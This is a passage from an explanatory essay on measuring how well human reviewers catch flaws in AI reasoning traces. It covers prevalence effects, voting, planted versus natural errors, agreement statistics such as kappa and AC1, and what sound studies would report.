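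Researchers still have a good reason to include plenty of flaws, since a larger number gives a more precise estimate of the hit rate. If a reviewer catches 7 flaws out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If the reviewer catches 35 out of 50, it runs from about 55% to 82%.

### People miss more when flaws are rare

These calculations assume that the reviewer behaves the same way in all three studies, and people probably don't. Psychologists have studied this with visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

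People might miss rare targets because they see them less well, or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, and the results favour the second explanation. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change consistently. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Effects tended to be larger in small studies, so the average effect may be overestimated.

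Reluctance to flag flaws could by itself change the imaginary reviewer's scores a lot. On the standard statistical model of such decisions, a reviewer who becomes cautious enough to cut false alarms from 15% to 5% will also catch fewer flaws, about 47% instead of 70%. If 10% of the traces are flawed, raw accuracy rises from 83.5% to about 90%, even though the reviewer now misses more than half of the flaws. Balanced accuracy falls from 77.5% to 71%, but the reviewer is no worse at telling flawed traces from sound ones. Balanced accuracy therefore corrects for the share of flawed traces, but not for the effect of that share on how readily the reviewer flags a trace.

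Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

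The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues explain that a cleaner comparison was impossible because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer, and nobody could read thousands of healthy scans in a laboratory. Under the same statistical model, the rates also suggest that the radiologists were somewhat better at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the laboratory, which a change in caution wouldn't explain.

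It is less clear how far the tendency to miss rare targets carries over to reasoning traces. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of traces often get no feedback, and in some classification tasks without it, people instead broadened a category to include milder cases as examples of it became rare. A reviewer who sees few real errors might likewise start flagging clumsy steps. Most of the search studies also had targets in only 2% to 5% of items, and few went above 10%, so they offer little evidence on how results differ when a quarter of items contain targets rather than half.

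### A vote can make it worse

Many projects have several people judge each item and use the majority verdict. If three people like the imaginary reviewer make mistakes independently, their majority verdict will catch 78% of flaws and raise false alarms on only 6% of sound traces. But if each person has only a 49% chance of catching a flaw, the majority verdict of seven people will catch it about 48% of the time.

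*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven missed even more. The students received no feedback during the main task, but they knew the share of cancerous cells in advance. Telling reviewers that flaws are rare may therefore be enough to make them miss more of them.

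The team then tested remedies with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a site where people compete to label medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous, but the team varied the share of cancerous cells in a separate set of images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed one, but they also raised more false alarms.

Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and the team used the images with known answers to correct these probabilities for the participants' reluctance. When cancerous cells were as rare in the feedback images as in the rest, combining nine yes-or-no verdicts missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while combining nine corrected probabilities missed about 9%, with false alarms on only about 3% of healthy cells. Lightman and colleagues already mixed test problems into their labelling rounds,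 so a similar project could try the same correction.

### Rare mistakes by an AI

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and a simulated AI drew a box around the shape it had supposedly identified as a T. People could check at a glance whether the box marked the right shape. When it marked the wrong one, they nearly always noticed if the AI was right on 50% of images, but significantly less often if it was right on 95%.

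The evidence is weak because each person in the 95% group saw only two such mistakes. A larger experiment with AI accuracy between 70% and 90% showed only a non-significant downward trend. Matzen and colleagues also found that when the AI missed a T, people using it were less likely to find the T than people working without AI.

The experiments on reasoning traces each used a fixed mix of flawed and sound items, so they can't show how reviewers would respond to a different mix. A team could test the effect of the mix fairly easily by giving two groups the same 20 flawed traces, combined with 20 sound traces for one group and 180 for the other.

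### Planted and natural flaws

Researchers also have to decide where the flaws come from. Lim and colleagues planted the flaws in their study because natural errors are hard to control across formats. A model might make a mistake when it writes a plan but not when it writes plain steps, so comparing the two formats would also mean comparing two different problems.

Planting flaws also lets researchers choose how many of each kind to include and score every reviewer against the same list. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 participants looked for 12 errors planted in AI-assisted student writing: four invented citations, four logical fallacies and four conclusions that didn't match the evidence. They caught 53.9% on average. With natural errors, the researchers would have had to find the errors first, and might not have found enough of each kind.

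Studies that plant errors can give misleading results if the planted errors differ from the ones models usually make. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) planted calculation errors in model-written solutions, then examined 74 faulty traces that GPT-4 had produced by itself. Only seven contained a calculation error of the planted type. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that such errors occur naturally, but reviewers who catch every planted miscalculation could still be bad at catching the flaws in the other 67 traces.

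How researchers edit the trace also affects how easily reviewers find the error. Suppose a solution calculates 4 × 3 = 12 and then adds 5 to get 17. If the researchers change the 12 to 14 and leave the 17 alone, a reviewer may notice that the next line doesn't follow. If they also change the 17 to 19, the reviewer has to check the multiplication to find the error.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares planted errors with errors the model made itself, but uses automated checks instead of human reviewers. It tests a system that turns a question into a database query, writes an answer from the results and decides whether to hold back the answer as unreliable. The researchers planted eight kinds of error. When an error changed the query, they ran the broken query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the new results. Checks that relied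 on an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of the planted errors, but the system's overall score held back only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

The planted errors came from the same checklist as the system's checks, which probably explains much of the gap. The system was also already holding back some of the unaltered answers, so the planted errors did not cause every rejection. A study of human reviewers could have a similar problem if it trains them to recognise six kinds of error and then plants those six.

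No published experiment seems to have compared how well people find planted and natural flaws in the same kind of reasoning trace. Planted flaws could be harder to find, rather than easier, because a researcher who wants a difficult test can make a flaw less noticeable than those a model produces by accident.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI systems on errors planted in research papers, warns that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. It suggests estimating this from how often reviewers catch each kind. If they catch only 10% of one kind, the true number would be about ten times the number they find. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't work for errors that nobody ever catches. Seven of the planted errors escaped every system, and all the systems struggled with omissions.

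Kamoi and colleagues argue that artificial mistakes can't test error detection in realistic settings, so they chose tasks that models often got wrong. They found natural errors in about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of those from the weaker Llama 2. These errors were realistic, but a user would see far fewer of them on most tasks.

Another problem with natural flaws is that experts have to find them before a study can score reviewers, and the experts may miss some. Suppose a set of traces contains 100 flaws, and the experts who write the answer key find 80. If a reviewer catches 60 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20, the study will report a hit rate of 75% when the true rate is 65%, and will count the 5 extra catches as false alarms.

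This can also happen with planted flaws, if the original text already had a flaw that the researchers missed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* notes that experts would have to check each objection by hand to measure how many are right.

### Kappa when nearly all verdicts are the same

The share of flawed traces also affects kappa, which measures agreement between reviewers beyond chance. Suppose two reviewers both have the imaginary reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate and make mistakes independently. Their kappa will be 0.31 if half of the traces are flawed, 0.17 if 10% are, and 0.12 if 90% are.

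In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge human- and AI-written comments from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged criticisms of papers rather than a model's reasoning, but their results clearly show what can happen to kappa.

Two scientists independently judged whether the criticism was correct in 568 of the human-written comments. They agreed on 84.7% of them. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.12 as measured by kappa, but 0.81 as measured by Gwet's AC1.

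The two measures define chance differently. If both scientists accept a share *p* of the comments, kappa sets chance agreement at p² + (1 − p)², and AC1 sets it at 2p(1 − p). A value of about 0.904 for *p* reproduces both published results:

kappa = (0.847 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826) ≈ 0.12

AC1 = (0.847 − 0.174) / (1 − 0.174) ≈ 0.81

Kappa treats 82.6% agreement as chance, so 84.7% is hardly any better.

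Kim and colleagues treat the low kappa as a known paradox of lopsided data and use AC1 as their main measure. But the low kappa also points to a real problem, since when one scientist thought a criticism was wrong, the other usually disagreed. The same calculation implies that both scientists rejected about 11 of the 568 comments, while only one rejected another 87.

The two scientists' AC1 agreement score was 0.81, but they would have scored about 0.79 if each had rejected 9.6% of the comments at random. The 0.81 therefore doesn't show that they agreed about which comments were wrong.

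For the 340 AI-written comments, raw agreement (87.6%) and AC1 (0.84) were only slightly higher, but kappa was much higher, at 0.47. By the same calculation, both scientists rejected about 25 of these comments, and only one of them rejected another 42. They agreed much more often about which AI-written comments were wrong, but only kappa shows this clearly.

Agreement can also depend on what reviewers are asked. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) had eight people judge steps of model reasoning for relevance, calculation, consistency and overall correctness. Their agreement varied widely, which a single average for all four questions would not show. The paper attributes the variation to differences in how people reason.

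### Which results can be compared

The main studies differ in nearly every choice described above. In the table, the percentage after "natural" or "planted" is the share of items that were flawed.

| Study | Reviewers | Material | Flaws | Aids | Unit scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Doctoral-level experts | Omni-MATH solutions | Natural, 76% | Reference solutions | Three people naming the same step | Immediate agreement on 47.8% of flawed solutions |
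| Dekoninck and colleagues | Olympiad-level judges | Competition proofs | Natural, 57% | Official solutions where available; later, an AI's list of possible problems | Two people giving the same verdict | 90.4% agreement |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Experts | GPT-4 and Llama 2 responses | Natural, 62% to 81% | Practice items | One person | 82% to 100% of flaws caught |
| Recchia and colleagues, chatbot study | Online participants | Two-choice questions | Natural, 25% | Could question the model | One person | Right on 37.5% of the model's errors |
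| Zhu and colleagues | Undergraduates | Answers to competition problems | Natural, 50% | None, or a justification | One person | 83.6% correct without it, 80.9% with it |
| Zhou and colleagues | Undergraduates | Grade-school solutions | Planted, 90% | Four layouts | One person | 73.5% correct with plain text, 85.6% with a diagram |
| Lim and colleagues | Students | Short traces | Planted, just under half | Same problem in six formats | One person | With plain steps, 22 of 24 flaws caught and 2 false alarms in 26 |
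| Shi and colleagues | Online participants | Questions from eight datasets | Natural, 35% | None, or three AI answers | Vote of three | Right on 36.7% of the model's errors without help, 20.6% with it |

Comparisons are safest between results in the same row. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned students to layouts and gave every group the same mix of flaws, so their plain-text and diagram results can be compared directly. Zhu and colleagues' two results can also be compared with each other. The comparison in the last row is weaker because there is no record that Shi and colleagues assigned people at random.

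Comparisons between rows can easily mislead. Students scored 85.6% on diagrams, below the 90% they would have scored by flagging everything. They scored 80.9% on justifications, where flagging everything would have scored only 50%.

The 47.8% and 90.4% at the top of the table don't show how much harder it is to check solutions than proofs, because the two studies measured agreement differently. Zheng and colleagues counted agreement among three experts, which is less likely than agreement between the two judges in the proof study. If each of those judges was wrong 5% of the time, as Dekoninck and colleagues estimate, three judges would all agree on about 86% of proofs. Zheng and colleagues' experts also had to name the same step to count as agreeing.

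Similar accuracy figures can measure different things. Recchia's participants were right on 37.5% of the model's errors and Shi's unaided participants on 36.7%, but Recchia's figure is for individuals who could question the model, while Shi's is for votes by people who couldn't. If people are each right 41% of the time on yes-or-no questions of equal difficulty, a three-person majority vote will be right only 37% of the time. Shi's participants may therefore have been right more than 36.7% of the time individually.

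### What a sound study would report

A study that avoided these problems would publish:

- The number of flawed and sound items that reviewers flagged, and how often they picked the right step. Readers could then work out the raw accuracy for a different mix and see whether a high score came from flagging nearly everything.
- What reviewers knew about the share of flawed items and whether they received feedback, because both can change how readily people object. A second group with fewer flaws would show how much this matters.
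- Where the flaws came from. If the researchers planted them, readers need to know whether they changed the later steps to match. Including some natural flaws would show whether reviewers find the planted ones easier.
- How the team made its answer key, and what it did when a reviewer raised an objection that wasn't in the key. An incomplete or doubtful key can turn a good catch into a false alarm.
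- How many items the team discarded, and whether reviewers had a reference solution. Both can make the task look easier than it would be for someone checking a new trace alone.
- Individual verdicts as well as votes, since a vote can hide how well one person would do and can make a shared tendency to miss flaws worse.
- For each pair of reviewers, how many items both flagged, only one flagged and neither flagged. Readers could calculate kappa or AC1 from these counts, and would also see whether the reviewers had flagged the same items.
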